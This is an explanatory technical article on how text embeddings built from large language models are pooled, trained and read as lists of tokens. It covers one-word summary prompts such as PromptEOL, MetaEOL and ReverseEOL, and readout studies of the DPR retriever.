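# Reading the meaning of LLM text embeddings: one-word summaries and key tokens

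## How a text becomes a vector and how the vector is read as words

A text embedding is a list of numbers that represents a whole text, such as a sentence, a search query or a document. Texts with similar meanings should get similar lists, so a search engine can compare embeddings to find a relevant passage even when it shares no words with the query. Software also compares embeddings to group documents, detect duplicates and retrieve passages for chatbots. The three models in *Qwen3 Embedding* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) produce 1,024, 2,560 and 4,096 numbers per text. The numbers have no labels, and a person reading them learns nothing about the text.

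An embedder is a model that turns texts into embeddings. Developers now build many embedders from large language models, and the original language model is called the embedder's backbone. A language model already has a part that turns vectors into words, which may offer a way to read embeddings. Most of what follows depends on whether that part still works on embeddings, which it was not designed to process.

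### From text to hidden states

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, for instance, splits "Colosseum" into four tokens (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The model then looks up a vector for each token and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which revises them. Every layer includes an attention step, which updates the vector at each token's position using the vectors at other positions. In a model that generates text, this step can use only the vectors at that position and earlier ones. The vector at a given position after a given layer is called a hidden state.

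After the last layer comes the unembedding matrix, which holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. Write $h$ for a hidden state that has passed through the last layer and the rescaling step that follows it, and $w_t$ for the unembedding vector of token $t$. The model scores every token by a dot product (multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results) and turns the scores into probabilities:

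$$p(t) = \frac{e^{w_t \cdot h}}{\sum_v e^{w_v \cdot h}}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, which in the largest version of GPT-2 is 50,257 tokens, each with a vector of 1,600 numbers. The model makes this prediction at every position in the text, although a chat program shows only the last prediction.

### Pooling

A text of $n$ tokens leaves $n$ hidden states in the last layer, and an embedding has to be one vector whatever the length of the text. The rule that gets from many to one is pooling. Nie, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *A Text is Worth Several Tokens*, write the common rules as a single weighted sum:

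$$h = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j h_j, \qquad \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j = 1$$

Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final position, while mean pooling weights every position equally. Position-weighted mean pooling gives later positions more weight, with $\alpha_j = j/(1+2+\dots+n)$, so the tokens of a four-token text get weights 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4.

One-way attention is the reason to favour late positions. The first token's hidden state cannot reflect anything after it, and only the last position has access to the whole text. Muennighoff (2022), in *SGPT*, proposed the position-weighted mean as a compromise. In a fine-tuned model of 125 million parameters, it did better than either the plain mean or the last token, and its lead over the plain mean grew in a model ten times larger. Some later embedders still use the last token. The Qwen3 embedders append an end-of-text token to the input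 and take its hidden state, and *Beyond the Final Embedding* (2026) lists last-token pooling for the small Jina v5 model.

### Why the output layer goes

Nie and colleagues write a language model as $F = g \circ f$, where $g$ is the output layer and $f$ is everything before it. An embedder keeps $f$ and discards $g$, because a search index can store a far shorter vector for each document instead of tens of thousands of token scores. Removing $g$ also makes the model smaller, by 206 million parameters in the case of Muennighoff's largest embedder.

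The model left after this change is a poor embedder. Nie and colleagues blame its one-way attention and its original training task, which was to predict the next token, not to compare texts. The last hidden state of "She saddled the horse and rode into the" has to favour words such as "woods" or "town", but it need not sum up the sentence. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) makes the same point formally: training on next-token prediction pulls the hidden state towards the unembedding vector of the actual next token and pushes it away from the vectors of all the others. This hurts similarity comparisons between texts but helps us read embeddings as words, because hidden states and unembedding vectors are trained in the same space and the dot product between them therefore has a meaning.

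One common fix is a one-word prompt, which includes the text and asks for its meaning in one word, so that the next token has to be a summary. The other is to change the model's weights, which first requires a measure of similarity.

### Cosine similarity and contrastive training

The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two embeddings divided by the product of their lengths:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

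Cosine similarity depends on the directions of two vectors and not on their lengths. It is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

Contrastive training fine-tunes the model so that matching texts get a high similarity and other texts a low one. The matches may be a question and its answer, a query and a relevant document, or a sentence and another that follows from it. For a text with embedding $h$, a match $h^+$ and several non-matches $h^-_j$, the loss is

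$$L = -\log \frac{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{s(h,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_j e^{s(h,h^-_j)/\tau}}$$

where $s$ is the similarity, usually the cosine, and $\tau$ is a small number called the temperature. The fraction is close to 1, and the loss close to 0, when the match clearly beats everything else in the batch. The temperature decides what counts as clearly. Suppose the match has a cosine of 0.8 and a single non-match has 0.6. At $\tau = 1$ the fraction is only 0.55, and the model still has much to gain from separating them. At $\tau = 0.05$, which is equivalent to the setting Muennighoff used, the fraction is already 0.98.

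The non-matches are mostly other texts in the same batch. Using them takes little extra compute, but some may be good matches that nobody labelled, so Zhang and colleagues leave out any candidate whose similarity exceeds that of the labelled match by more than 0.1. They trained the Qwen3 embedders first on about 150 million text pairs written by a language model, then on a smaller, high-quality set that included about 12 million of those pairs.

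The contrastive loss depends only on whether the right texts are near each other, not on tokens or the unembedding matrix. Any rotation of the whole space would leave the loss unchanged but make every vector unreadable through the old output layer. So if a contrastively trained embedding still points to sensible words, that is a discovery about the model, since the training objective does not require it.

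### The scores that measure an embedder

For sentence-similarity datasets, researchers report the Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the embedder's cosines put the sentence pairs in the same order as human judges do. For search, they report nDCG@10, which adds up the relevance of the first ten results, giving lower-ranked results less weight, and divides by the highest total any ranking could reach. The standard collection of such tests is *MTEB* (Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues, 2022), which has 58 datasets covering eight kinds of task. *MMTEB* (2025) expands it to more than 500 tasks. Papers often multiply these scores by 100.

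An embedding model's score on one kind of task is a poor predictor of its score on another. In the original MTEB results, a supervised version of SimCSE averaged 79.1 on sentence similarity and 21.8 on retrieval. A 5.8-billion-parameter SGPT model trained on search data scored slightly lower on sentence similarity (78.1) but more than twice as high on retrieval (50.3). The two tasks evidently involve different kinds of similarity, and an average over MTEB hides this difference.

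### The token readout

To read an embedding as words, one puts the discarded output layer back. The score of token $t$ is the dot product of its unembedding vector with the embedding:

$$\text{score}(t) = w_t \cdot h$$

The token readout lists the vocabulary tokens that rank highest by this score, often the top ten. It needs no training, only the embedding and the backbone's unembedding matrix. If the readout works well, the list should contain key tokens, meaning tokens that carry the main content of the text or are closely related to it.

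The meaning of the list depends on how the vector was produced. For an unmodified backbone with last-token pooling, the list is the model's ranking of possible next tokens. With mean pooling, $h$ is a vector that the model never computed at any position, but because the dot product is linear, its score for "horse" is the average of the scores for "horse" at all positions. The list therefore ranks tokens by their average next-token score across the text. Contrastive training changes the hidden states, so neither description holds afterward.

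Some models use one matrix both to look up the input tokens and to score the output, while others use separate ones. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) compared the two designs early in the training of OLMo-1B, an openly documented model. The separate input matrix had barely changed from its random starting values, while the output matrix and the shared matrix had both changed a lot and were similar to each other. So if a model has two matrices, the output matrix is the right one for reading a vector as words.

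The idea goes back to a 2020 post about GPT-2, which called it the "logit lens" ("logit" is the technical name for a token's score). The post applied the output layer to hidden states from the middle of the network, a use it was not designed for, and the results often made sense. For a text that broke off at "We train GPT-3, an aut", the lens showed "oreceptor" as the likely continuation in the middle layers and the correct "oregressive" in later ones. The proposed explanation was that each layer adds a correction to its input instead of rewriting it, so the vectors tend to stay in the same coordinates from layer to layer. This does not always happen. On one passage given to GPT-Neo-2.7B, a similar model, the lens produced nothing interpretable before layer 21. An unreadable vector may therefore still contain a lot of information in a form that the output layer cannot decode.

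The tokens read from a vector show what information it makes available, but later computation may not use that information. Lincroft and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt about the Eiffel Tower. At layer 20, the hidden state at the word "Tower" had "France" as its top token and "Paris" as its third. They then copied that hidden state into the same layer of a run on "The Colosseum is in the city of", and the model's answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris". This change shows that the information can affect the model's output, which the token list alone could not show. For an embedding, the later computation is usually the cosine with another embedding, so the corresponding test is to change the vector or the text and see whether the similarities change.

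### An example in three dimensions

Suppose a toy model's vectors have three entries, which measure how common a word is, how closely it relates to animals, and how closely it relates to money. A text about horses has the embedding $h = (3, 1.4, 0.1)$. The vocabulary has four tokens.

| Token | Unembedding vector | Dot product with $h$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | (2, 0, 0) | 6 + 0 + 0 | 6 |
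| horse | (0.5, 2, 0) | 1.5 + 2.8 + 0 | 4.3 |
| riding | (0.5, 1.5, 0) | 1.5 + 2.1 + 0 | 3.6 |
| bank | (0.5, 0, 2) | 1.5 + 0 + 0.2 | 1.7 |

"The" scores highest, although the text is about horses. Converted to next-token probabilities, the scores are about 78% for "the", 14% for "horse", 7% for "riding" and 1% for "bank". The embedding gives "horse" a much higher score than "bank", but its large first entry, which reflects how common a word is, raises "the" above both. Without this entry, "horse" leads with a score of 2.8 and "the" falls to 0.

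The length of a token's vector also affects its score. "Horse" scores higher than "riding" by dot product partly because its vector is longer. By cosine, which ignores length, "riding" (0.69) would rank above "horse" (0.63). Nie and colleagues use the dot product for every embedder, including those designed for cosine comparison, because the model originally decoded its hidden states this way.

The vectors in real models have thousands of entries, none of them labelled "animals" or the like, but commonness does have a close counterpart. In all four model families they examined, with sizes from 0.4 to 405 billion parameters, Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found a direction in the unembedding matrix along which a token's score tracks the logarithm of its frequency in ordinary text. The direction is absent before training and appears early in training. A hidden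 state lies further along it when the context provides little information. For example, it lies further along after a prompt that opens with "In this world" than after one that opens with "In the Louvre". A direction need not line up with any single entry of the vector, but some individual entries account for much of the model's tendency to predict common tokens. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, found that 36 of the 5,120 entries in the last layer of Pythia-12B took extreme values on most inputs. When they set all the other entries to zero, the model predicted "the" for 15,272 of 50,000 passages, and the number of different tokens it predicted fell from 7,504 to 195. The mechanism is common but not universal, since two of the eight models in that study, OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, hardly depended on their extreme entries.

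Text embeddings show the same bias toward frequent tokens. In *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) applied the readout to unmodified Qwen, Llama and Mistral models and found that the top-ranked tokens were mostly frequent and uninformative.

### Contents, top tokens and similarity

In the small example, $h$ contains the information that the text is about horses, but the first of the top tokens does not show it and similarity hardly depends on it. The second entry of $h$ is 1.4 and the third is 0.1, so a simple rule that compares the two would sort animal texts from money texts without error. Suppose a second text, about banking, has the embedding $(3, 0.1, 1.4)$. Its cosine with the horse text is 0.85, which looks like a close match, but commonness contributes 9 of the 9.28 in the dot product. On the other two entries alone,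 the cosine would be 0.14.

Researchers usually judge what a vector contains by what a probe can recover from it. A probe is a simple classifier trained on vectors with known labels and tested on new ones. In *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models*, Sun, Lu and colleagues (2026) had three chat models play 30 characters and tried to tell from the hidden states which character was speaking. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a linear probe reached 0.97 on the Llama model. A classifier that looked only at which stored vectors were nearest by cosine reached 0.77 on the same hidden states, so cosine similarity missed much of the information the probe recovered. For Qwen the figures were 0.73 and 0.56, and for Mistral 0.80 and 0.57. The size of the gap will vary, since these were chat models rather than embedders and the gap was much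 smaller when the task was to judge the sentiment of single sentences. *Testing the assumptions about the geometry of sentence embedding spaces* (2025) also reports that different ways of making a sentence vector from the model RoBERTa gave vectors that lay close together but performed very differently on tests of linguistic information.

The top tokens show only which of the vocabulary's fixed directions agree best with the vector, after adjusting for the effects of commonness and length on the ranking. A token can be missing from the top ten because the information is absent, because no single token expresses it, or because tokens for stronger information rank higher, and the list alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. Negation is an obvious concern, since a list with "movie" and "enjoyed" at the top would fit both a sentence that praises a film and one that says nobody enjoyed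 it.

Similarity is a property of two vectors together, which is the starting point of the survey *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (Opitz, Möller and colleagues, 2025). What one text's embedding contains affects the score only to the extent that the other text's embedding varies along the same directions. How far cosine can be trusted depends on the shape of the whole space. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared cosine with 18 other measures on 19 models. In the nine models where a few directions held much of the variation, the best alternative beat cosine by 0.055 in Spearman correlation on average. In the other ten, which included most of the contrastively trained embedders, the advantage was 0.001. E5-Mistral was an exception because its variation was still concentrated in a few directions after contrastive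 training.

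## Prompting experiments that ask for the meaning in one word

An unmodified language model embeds sentences poorly without a prompt. Lin, Li and colleagues report in *ReverseEOL* (2026) that using the last token of the bare sentence as the embedding in LLaMA-2-7B gives an average Spearman correlation of 31.9 (multiplied by 100) on seven standard similarity datasets. A one-word prompt asks the model to summarize the sentence in one word, and the embedding is taken from the position where the model would predict that word. This raises the average to between 70 and 75, depending on the layer, without changing the weights. It should also make the embedding easier to interpret.

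### From a blank to a one-word prompt

The approach began with BERT, an older language model trained to fill in blanks using the words on both sides. In 2022, the PromptBERT method placed each sentence in the template *This sentence: "[text]" means [blank].* and used BERT's output vector at the blank as the embedding. Without further training, this raised BERT's average score on the seven datasets from 52.6 with mean pooling to 67.9.

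In *Scaling Sentence Embeddings with Large Language Models*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2023) adapted the template to models that generate text from left to right. They first ended the template after "means" and used the hidden state of its last token as the embedding. In OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion parameters, this worked better than both mean pooling and taking the last token of the sentence without a template. But no OPT model did better than BERT, which has 110 million parameters.

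To find out why, they went back to BERT's template and deleted the full stop at the end. On the development set of STS-B, one of the seven datasets, the correlation fell from 73.44 to 33.89. They explain that a full stop straight after the blank leaves room for only one word, so BERT has to condense the whole meaning into it. Without the full stop, the blank could be the start of a long explanation. A left-to-right model always has this problem, because it cannot use the text that follows.

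In *Simple Techniques for Enhancing Sentence Embeddings in Generative Language Models*, Zhang, Chang and Li (2024) repeated the test with other punctuation marks and with multiple blanks, whose vectors they averaged.

| End of BERT's template | 1 blank | 2 blanks | 3 blanks | 4 blanks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27.2 | – | – | – |
| Full stop | 73.6 | 73.9 | 74.5 | 71.8 |
| Exclamation mark | 77.6 | 76.6 | 76.0 | 73.5 |
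| Question mark | 75.3 | 75.2 | 75.4 | 73.6 |

With a full stop in the template, adding a second and third blank helps slightly, whereas it should do clear harm if the limit to one word were the cause. A simpler explanation is that English sentences end in punctuation, so when the template has none, BERT may fill the final blank with a punctuation mark. The vector there would then represent that mark instead of a meaning. Decoding the blank with and without the full stop would test this.

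### The template and what it decodes to

Whatever the right account of BERT, the idea worked on generative models. Jiang and colleagues named their new template PromptEOL, for "explicit one-word limitation":

*This sentence: "[text]" means in one word: "*

The opening words and the first pair of quotation marks present the text as something to describe, whereas the model would tend to continue a bare text. "Means" makes the next words a description of the text, and "in one word" is meant to make the first token carry that description rather than begin a long paraphrase. The most likely token after "in one word" could well be a colon or a quotation mark, and the hidden state would then mostly encode punctuation. The template therefore ends with a colon and an unclosed quotation mark, so that a content word is the natural continuation. The same two marks introduce the text at the start of the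 template, which gives the model an example of content following them.

The summary token is therefore a quotation mark. This token is the same for every text, and its hidden state is informative only because the model has to predict the next word from it.

Jiang and colleagues give one decoded example. For "A jockey riding a horse.", the hidden state has its highest dot product with a word for "equestrian". When they removed "in one word" from the template, the top word became "The", presumably the start of a longer explanation. The example shows what the phrase is for, but it is a single sentence, and they also used that sentence, paired with "Equestrian", in the demonstrations they wrote for the model.

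Zhang and colleagues compared the one-word template with two that don't limit the answer to one word, one ending in "means something" and the other in "can be summarized as". On LLaMA-2-7B, the one-word template scored 70.0 and the others 55.1 and 46.6. On OPT-6.7B, the scores were 72.1, 56.8 and 68.4. Both alternatives also lack the final colon and quotation mark, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the words "in one word". After contrastive training, the wording made little difference, and all three templates scored between 85.3 and 85.8 on every model.

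A recent experiment on a different task suggests that much of the benefit comes from setting up any answer, not specifically a one-word answer. *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (Mantha, 2026) used a frozen model, Granite-4.2-3B, to turn exam questions and answer options into vectors, then trained two small networks to place each question near its right answer. With the last layer and the same training settings throughout, accuracy on 4,000 validation questions was 37.5% for bare text, 47.1% with simple "Question" and "Answer" labels, and 50.1% with a one-word template (guessing would give 25%). Each figure comes from one training run, but Mantha treats only differences below about two points as noise, so the template's three-point advantage over the labels is small but probably real.

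### Demonstrations and model size

Language models often do a task better when the prompt includes an example of it. An embedding task has no written answers to use as examples, so Jiang and colleagues put together 300 pairs of a text and a word. ChatGPT supplied the words for 100 sentences from the STS-B training set, and the other 200 pairs were dictionary definitions with the words they define, such as "meat from a deer" and "Venison". For each model, they tried the pairs one at a time as an example before the text to be embedded and kept the pair that scored best on the STS-B development set.

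Only one of the 300 demonstrations helped the smallest OPT model, while about 98% helped the model with 2.7 billion parameters. The best demonstration for the largest model was the definition of "Tutorial", which raised its average by 9.4 points. Few of the test sentences are likely to involve tutoring, so the demonstration probably helps by showing the form of the answer.

The table gives the results by size. The classification column is an average over seven tasks, such as telling positive reviews from negative ones. For each task, the researchers trained a simple classifier on the embeddings.

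| OPT parameters | Similarity | Similarity with a demonstration | Classification accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 67.0 | 67.5 | – |
| 350 million | 65.0 | 69.0 | – |
| 1.3 billion | 73.2 | 77.5 | 89.9 |
| 2.7 billion | 69.3 | 78.2 | 90.8 |
| 6.7 billion | 72.1 | 79.1 | 91.3 |
| 13 billion | 71.9 | 79.0 | 91.2 |
| 30 billion | 72.4 | 78.9 | 91.3 |
| 66 billion | 68.8 | 78.2 | 91.5 |

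Without a demonstration, the model with 1.3 billion parameters did best on similarity, and the one with 66 billion did worse than most of the others. Classification accuracy kept improving slowly with size, rising in LLaMA from 91.1% at 7 billion parameters to 92.1% at 65 billion. The larger models' embeddings therefore seem to hold at least as much information about the sentence, but in a form that a trained classifier captures better than cosine similarity does.

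Larger models do not reliably score higher, partly because of the choice of layer. Lei, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Task Prompting Elicits Embeddings from Large Language Models*, tested a variant of the prompt on LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Embeddings from the last layer scored 75.4, 75.0 and 75.4, respectively. Embeddings from a layer about a tenth of the way back from the end scored 77.0, 76.1 and 78.1, so the largest model did best. However, Lin and colleagues read Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters at the second-to-last layer and still found that the 3-billion model was best.

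### Variants of the prompt

Several teams have tried to get better embeddings from a frozen model than the basic prompt produces. Their published gains are hard to compare because most teams changed both the method and the layer they took the embedding from.

MetaEOL, by Lei and colleagues, replaces the single prompt with eight written by GPT-4, two each for text classification, sentiment analysis, paraphrase identification and information extraction. Each prompt describes its task and then limits the answer to one word, and the final embedding is the average of the eight vectors. On LLaMA-2-7B, this raised the similarity average from 70.0 to 76.0, with both methods' embeddings taken from the last layer. Averaging alone does not explain the gain, since averaging the original prompt with seven paraphrases of it lowered the score to 62.7.

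MetaEOL also shows that the tokens read from an embedding depend strongly on the question in the prompt. These are the ten highest-scoring tokens in Mistral-7B for a favourable film review, "Smart and alert, thirteen conversations about one thing is a small gem."

| Prompt | Top ten tokens |
|---|---|
| One-word prompt alone | I, one, a, thing, the, This, The, smart, It, it |
| Text classification | Culture, E, Pol, (line break), Bus, (quotation mark), Culture, educ, Te, Health |
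| Sentiment analysis | positive, pos, good, ext, good, very, neut, negative, smart, extremely |
| Paraphrase identification | smart, a, the, intelligent, The, short, clever, conc, A, conversation |
| Information extraction | gem, smart, thing, alert, small, conversation, Gem, thirteen, gem, a |

The task prompts bring up far more key tokens than the plain one, but some of the tokens come from the task rather than from the review. "Health" has no connection with the film, and "negative" is the opposite of the reviewer's opinion. Both are plausible answers to the prompt's question, and a reader who saw only the list could mistake them for the review's content.

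Zhang and colleagues proposed two changes that need less compute, each of which puts a fixed phrase before the usual template. "Pretended chain of thought" adds "After thinking step by step,". The model writes no steps, so the phrase can act only as context. "Knowledge enhancement" adds a statement that the main subjects and actions carry most of a sentence's meaning and that descriptive words matter less. On LLaMA-2-7B, the two prefixes scored 76.9 and 77.1, against 70.0 for the basic prompt.

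However, they read the basic prompt at the last layer and the new ones at the second-to-last. Another comparison in the paper separates the effect of the layer from that of the prompt. Its figures are labelled as seven-dataset averages but match the paper's STS-B scores. Moving the basic prompt back one layer raises its score from 71.7 to 76.3. Adding the pretended chain of thought at that layer gives 79.0, and knowledge enhancement gives 80.3. More than half of the apparent gain from "thinking step by step" therefore comes from the change of layer. Knowledge enhancement has a larger effect of its own, but it depends on the model, and on OPT-2.7B it cut the average from 69.3 to 63.8.

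One-way attention keeps the early words of a sentence from using the later ones. *Token Prepending* (Fu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) gets around this without training by changing the computation inside the model. It inserts a placeholder token just before the text and, after each of the first few layers, copies the summary token's hidden state into the placeholder's position. Every word of the text can then attend to a rough summary of the whole in the next layer. The copying stops after layer 8, and the embedding comes from layer 27 of 32. The procedure adds about 4% to the running time, while MetaEOL takes eight times as long as a single prompt.

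Fu and colleagues report that copying raises the score from 70.0 with the basic prompt to 77.2. The 70.0 is again a last-layer score, and Lin and colleagues report 74.9 for the same prompt at layer 27, so copying alone seems to add a little over two points. It adds less than one point when used with the better prompts.

ReverseEOL, the most recent of these methods, addresses the same limitation by changing the input instead of the model. Lin and colleagues embed the text once normally and once with its words reversed, in a template that begins "This reversed sentence", and average the two vectors. "The little dog is chasing a cat" becomes "cat a chasing is dog little The", so the representation of "dog" can now include information from "cat". The reversed embedding alone scored lower than the normal one (71.3 against 74.9), but their average scored 78.7. Averaging embeddings from two different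 prompts, with the text in its normal order, worked much less well. The basic prompt averaged with pretended chain of thought scored 76.8, which is below pretended chain of thought alone. Shuffling the words randomly instead of reversing them gave 76.7, so about half of the gain comes from adding a second word order of any kind.

Lin and colleagues also compared the methods on LLaMA-2-7B with what they describe as the same layer throughout, layer 27.

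| Method | Runs of the model per text | Similarity average |
|---|---|---|
| Basic one-word prompt | 1 | 74.9 |
| Knowledge enhancement | 1 | 77.1 |
| Pretended chain of thought | 1 | 77.2 |
| Token Prepending with pretended chain of thought | 1 | 77.5 |
| MetaEOL | 8 | 78.0 |
| ReverseEOL with the basic prompt | 2 | 78.7 |
| ReverseEOL with knowledge enhancement | 2 | 79.9 |

The layers may not be perfectly matched, since the knowledge enhancement results on all seven datasets are identical to those Zhang and colleagues published for the second-to-last layer. Even so, the differences are much smaller than the original papers suggest. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that all of these methods still perform worse than contrastively trained embedders.

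The two prefixes, pretended chain of thought and knowledge enhancement, seem to bring cosine similarity closer to human judgement while leaving the amount of information that classifiers can recover from the embeddings about the same. When Fu and colleagues trained classifiers on the embeddings, the basic prompt averaged 90.9%, pretended chain of thought 90.8% and knowledge enhancement 90.9%.

### Which layer and which position

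The last layer rarely gives the best embeddings for measuring similarity. Lei and colleagues found that the third-to-last layer worked well for both LLaMA-2-7B and Mistral-7B, with the basic prompt and with MetaEOL. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the best layer was the sixth-to-last with the pretended chain of thought prompt and the second-to-last with the knowledge enhancement prompt. The usual explanation is that the final layers specialise in choosing the next token and lose some of the meaning.

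Mantha's results fit a narrower version of this. Adding a hidden state from three quarters of the way through Granite to the last-layer one left accuracy at about 50%. Mantha's small networks could learn to reweight the last layer, so the earlier layers' main advantage may be that their vectors are better suited to cosine similarity, with little additional content. The middle layer alone gave chance-level accuracy with the one-word template, but the training run may have failed.

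The last layer may be better than earlier ones for reading an embedding's meaning. The token readout becomes a logit lens when applied to an earlier layer, and a logit lens does not always give sensible tokens. A developer who chooses layer 27 for its better similarity score therefore loses the exact link between the embedding and the model's answer.

All of these methods assume that one position can hold the summary. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) questioned this in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*. They gave 1,024 image captions to Qwen3-14B, each with an instruction to imagine the scene, and collected the last-layer hidden states of the 128 tokens it generated for each. They scored the embeddings by how well the similarities between captions agreed with a separate vision model's similarities between the matching pictures, with 1 meaning perfect agreement.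 The average over all generated tokens scored 0.41, higher than any single position. The average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.18, no better than the best single prompt tokens.

The advantage that earlier layers had for prompt tokens also disappeared for generated tokens, where the late layers did well. Wang and colleagues' result shows that a model can spread information about a text over many positions, though this took 128 steps of generation for each text. It does not show that the summary token is worse than a long continuation, because they did not test a one-word prompt.

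In one of their experiments, they inserted the phrase "Let me recall what I know" at the start of a reply. The phrase contains nothing about the scene, yet the hidden states at those tokens agreed much better with the pictures. The next token can therefore be a poor guide to what a hidden state contains.

### Is the word a fair description of the embedding?

At the last layer, the token readout of a summary token consists of the model's one-word answer and the runners-up. The readout is therefore a trustworthy report of the answer, but this doesn't mean the answer is a faithful summary of the vector, and similarity scores are weak evidence that it is.

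On LLaMA-2-7B, taking the embedding from layer 27 instead of the last layer raises the basic prompt's benchmark score from 70.0 to 74.9. The model's one-word answer comes from the last layer in both cases, so the word stays the same even though the score changes.

The word can also leave out things that the vector contains. Lei and colleagues trained a classifier on basic one-word embeddings from LLaMA-2-7B, and it told positive film reviews from negative ones with 90.6% accuracy. A prompt written for that task raised this only to 91.8%, so the basic embeddings already contained the sentiment. But when they decoded a negative review, they found mostly common function words, along with "movie", and no sign of the reviewer's opinion. They concluded that the embedding missed the sentiment, when in fact common words ranked above it in the list. EmbedFilter, a method that removes the directions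 favouring common words, also improves the similarity scores of one-word prompts.

Even where the top word is a good one, it is only the first entry in a ranking of the whole vocabulary. The odds between two tokens $a$ and $b$ depend on the difference between their scores:

$$\frac{p(a)}{p(b)} = e^{(w_a - w_b)\cdot h}$$

If "equestrian" leads "riding" by 0.1, the odds are about 1.1 to 1. A slight change in the vector would reverse the order but hardly affect any cosine, and a program that samples its words would produce either one almost equally often. Lin and colleagues observed something similar with the basic prompt and pretended chain of thought, which organised texts in almost the same way (above 0.9 on a measure where 1 is identical) but shared only 76% of their top ten tokens. The basic prompt and its reversed version shared 48%. Lin and colleagues take the new tokens as a sign of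 richer information, but some may equally be mistakes, since reversing "The little dog is chasing a cat" makes it harder to tell which animal is chasing the other.

A one-word limit is especially restrictive for texts with several parts. In the labels ChatGPT wrote for Jiang and colleagues, sentences about people playing a flute, a cello, a piano and a guitar all became "Music". A review that praises the acting and complains about the plot has no accurate one-word summary. Most of the evidence for one-word prompts comes from single sentences, where the problem is mild. On nine search datasets, which include longer texts, the basic prompt on LLaMA-2-7B scored only 26.9 out of 100, and ReverseEOL raised this to 34.2. Search is difficult for other reasons too, and PromptReps and DiffRetriever test more directly how useful the decoded tokens are for it. With MetaEOL, it makes sense to decode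 the eight vectors separately, because averaging them also averages the token scores, and a token that stands out under only one prompt then keeps an eighth of its lead.

The readout also lists tokens, which are often only pieces of words. "Educ", "neut" and "conc" in the film example are easy to complete, but "Te" could begin "technology", "television" or "teaching". For a word made of two pieces, the probability is

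$$p(\text{word}) = p(\text{piece}_1)\, p(\text{piece}_2 \mid \text{piece}_1)$$

The embedding determines only the first factor. The model has to take the first piece as input and run again to get the second factor. So a word such as "Horseback-riding", another of the demonstrations, can appear in the readout only through its first piece, which it shares with every other word that begins the same way.

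Finally, the answer depends on the wording of the question. When Lei and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words in their sentiment prompts with synonyms, often unnatural ones, the score varied by only about 0.7 points. Freer rewording is riskier, as the drop from 70.0 to 62.7 with seven paraphrases shows. Trained embedders can be similarly sensitive to the text around very short inputs. In *One Word Is Not Enough*, Ranjan (2025) gave single words to seven of them and compared the similarities between the embeddings with human ratings. For one commercial model, voyage-3, the correlation on a standard word list was −0.07 for the bare words, 0.39 with a space on either side, and 0.59 after the words "Represent the semantic concept:".

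## Observational studies that read embeddings as lists of tokens

Two research groups passed contrastively trained embeddings through the model's original output layer and got lists of tokens that made sense. This is more surprising than finding that a vector from a one-word prompt points to a word, since in that case the model was asked for one. The groups' main results are observational, because they did not alter the vectors. They read off the top tokens for large sets of texts and counted how many matched words in the text.

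### Search models built on BERT

Ram, Bezalel and colleagues (2022) examined dense retrievers, which are embedders trained to match questions with passages, in *What Are You Token About?* They focused on DPR, a 110-million-parameter retriever made by training BERT contrastively on Natural Questions, which pairs real search questions with Wikipedia passages that answer them.

BERT has its own output layer for filling in blanks. Unlike the unembedding step in GPT-style models, it first passes the vector through a small extra network, $g$, and then takes the dot product with each token's vector $v_t$:

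$$p(t) = \frac{e^{v_t \cdot g(h)}}{\sum_u e^{v_u \cdot g(h)}}$$

Ram and colleagues took this layer from the original BERT and fed DPR's vectors into it without further training. One might expect gibberish, because DPR's training had changed the encoder but not the output layer, which had been trained only to fill in single blanks, not to decode a vector that stands for a whole passage.

The lists were still readable. To measure this, Ram and colleagues took each question in the Natural Questions development set and found the tokens it shared with its answer passage, ignoring punctuation and function words such as "the". After DPR's training, 63% of these shared tokens were among the top 20 for the question vector, compared with 16% for BERT before that training. The figures for the passage vector were 53% and 8%. For 71% of the questions, the first token in the question's list appeared in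 both the question and the passage.

The passage result is more surprising, because a passage has about a hundred words and a question uses only a few of them. Ram and colleagues scored each token by the reciprocal of its rank in the passage's list, so a token ranked first scores 1 and a token ranked tenth scores 0.1. Passage tokens in general averaged 0.030, equivalent to about rank 33, while those that also occurred in the question averaged 0.261, equivalent to about rank 4. In BERT before DPR's training, the shared tokens averaged only 0.014. The training therefore taught the passage encoder to predict which of the passage's words people would ask about.

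The question lists also contained useful words that the question lacked. Search engineers have long added such words to queries to find passages that use different vocabulary, a technique called query expansion. Ram and colleagues counted a token as query expansion if it appeared in the question's list and in the answer passage but not in the question. Almost 14% of the top five tokens met this definition. Some were related terms, such as "michigan" for a question about where the Great Lakes meet the ocean. Others were answers. The list for a question about how many judges sit on the Supreme Court included both "justices" and "nine".

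"Nine" answers the question but doesn't appear in it. Ram and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned such answers in its original training or from similar questions in DPR's training set. Anyone using the readout to find out what a text said would therefore have to allow for tokens that are correct and relevant but absent from the text. Ram and colleagues also conjecture that the retriever uses these tokens to match questions with passages, but the lists show only that the tokens rank high.

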